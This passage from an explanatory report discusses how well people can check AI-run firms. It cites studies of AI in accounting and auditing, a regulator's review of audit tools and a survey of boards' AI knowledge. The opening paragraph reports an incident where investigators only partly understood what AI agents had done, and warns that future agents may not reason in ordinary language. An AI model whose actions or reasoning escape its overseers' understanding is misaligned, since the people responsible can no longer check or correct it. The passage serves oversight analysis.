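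Greenblatt thinks incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than better AI is helping people understand them. He pointed out that these agents reasoned in ordinary language, but future ones may not, and that teams of agents running whole companies would produce far more activity. This is one experienced investigator's opinion after one very complicated case. An AI-run firm could make investigations easier by separating its records by task and giving agents fewer ways to communicate. But three capable people, with good access and a lot of computing power, only partly understood what agents did in less than a week.

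### Accountants, audit firms and boards

The evidence from accounting is more favourable, partly because people there still do much of the checking. In the study by Choi and Xie mentioned in the previous section, accountants who used AI also kept ledgers that were about 12% more detailed by the researchers' measure. More detail helps an auditor, because a single line for "office costs" can hide more than ten separate ones. But the accountants chose whether to use AI, so the better organised ones may have adopted it first.

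In *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?*, Fedyk, Hodson, Khimich and Fedyk (2022) used more than 310,000 employees' CVs to estimate how much the 36 largest audit firms had invested in AI, based on how many people with AI skills each had hired. When a firm's investment was one standard deviation higher (a common measure of how much firms differ), its clients were 5% less likely to have to correct their accounts later. Its fees were also slightly lower.

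This is probably the best evidence that AI has improved real audits. But companies correct their accounts only when someone finds the error, so fewer corrections could also mean that fewer errors were found. The study also predates the current generation of AI, and it covered companies run by people. Firms that invested more in AI employed about 7% fewer accountants after four years. That fits the worry that fewer people will learn to recognise a suspicious entry, although a smaller staff could also be more skilled.

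Audit firms may not know whether their tools help. In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published a review of how the country's six largest audit firms approve and monitor automated tools, including AI. The firms had procedures for approving a tool before auditors used it, but did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality. A board that asked its auditor how many errors the software misses might therefore not have got a number, even though planting known errors in a test ledger would take fairly little work and provide one. The lack of measurement does not mean that the tools made audits worse.

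Writers often claim that 66% of directors have little or no knowledge of AI, and they credit the figure to both Deloitte and McKinsey. It comes from a Deloitte survey of nearly 700 directors and executives, published in 2025 as the second edition of *Governance of AI*. McKinsey has quoted it in its advice to boards, which probably explains the confusion.

The original finding also differs slightly from the claim, because respondents were describing their boards rather than themselves. Of these, 66% said their board had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI. A board with one expert and nine beginners might or might not be described that way. The figure was 79% in the previous edition, so boards seem to be learning, although the two surveys may not have reached similar companies. Deloitte sells advice on AI, so it has some interest in finding that boards need help.

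Even an accurate measure of directors' knowledge of AI would be a poor guide to whether they can check an AI-run firm. OpenAI's staff knew far more about AI than almost any board does, and they still misjudged the warnings in May and June. Surveys would be more useful if they asked directors when they last received a report that their company's AI agents had not helped to write.
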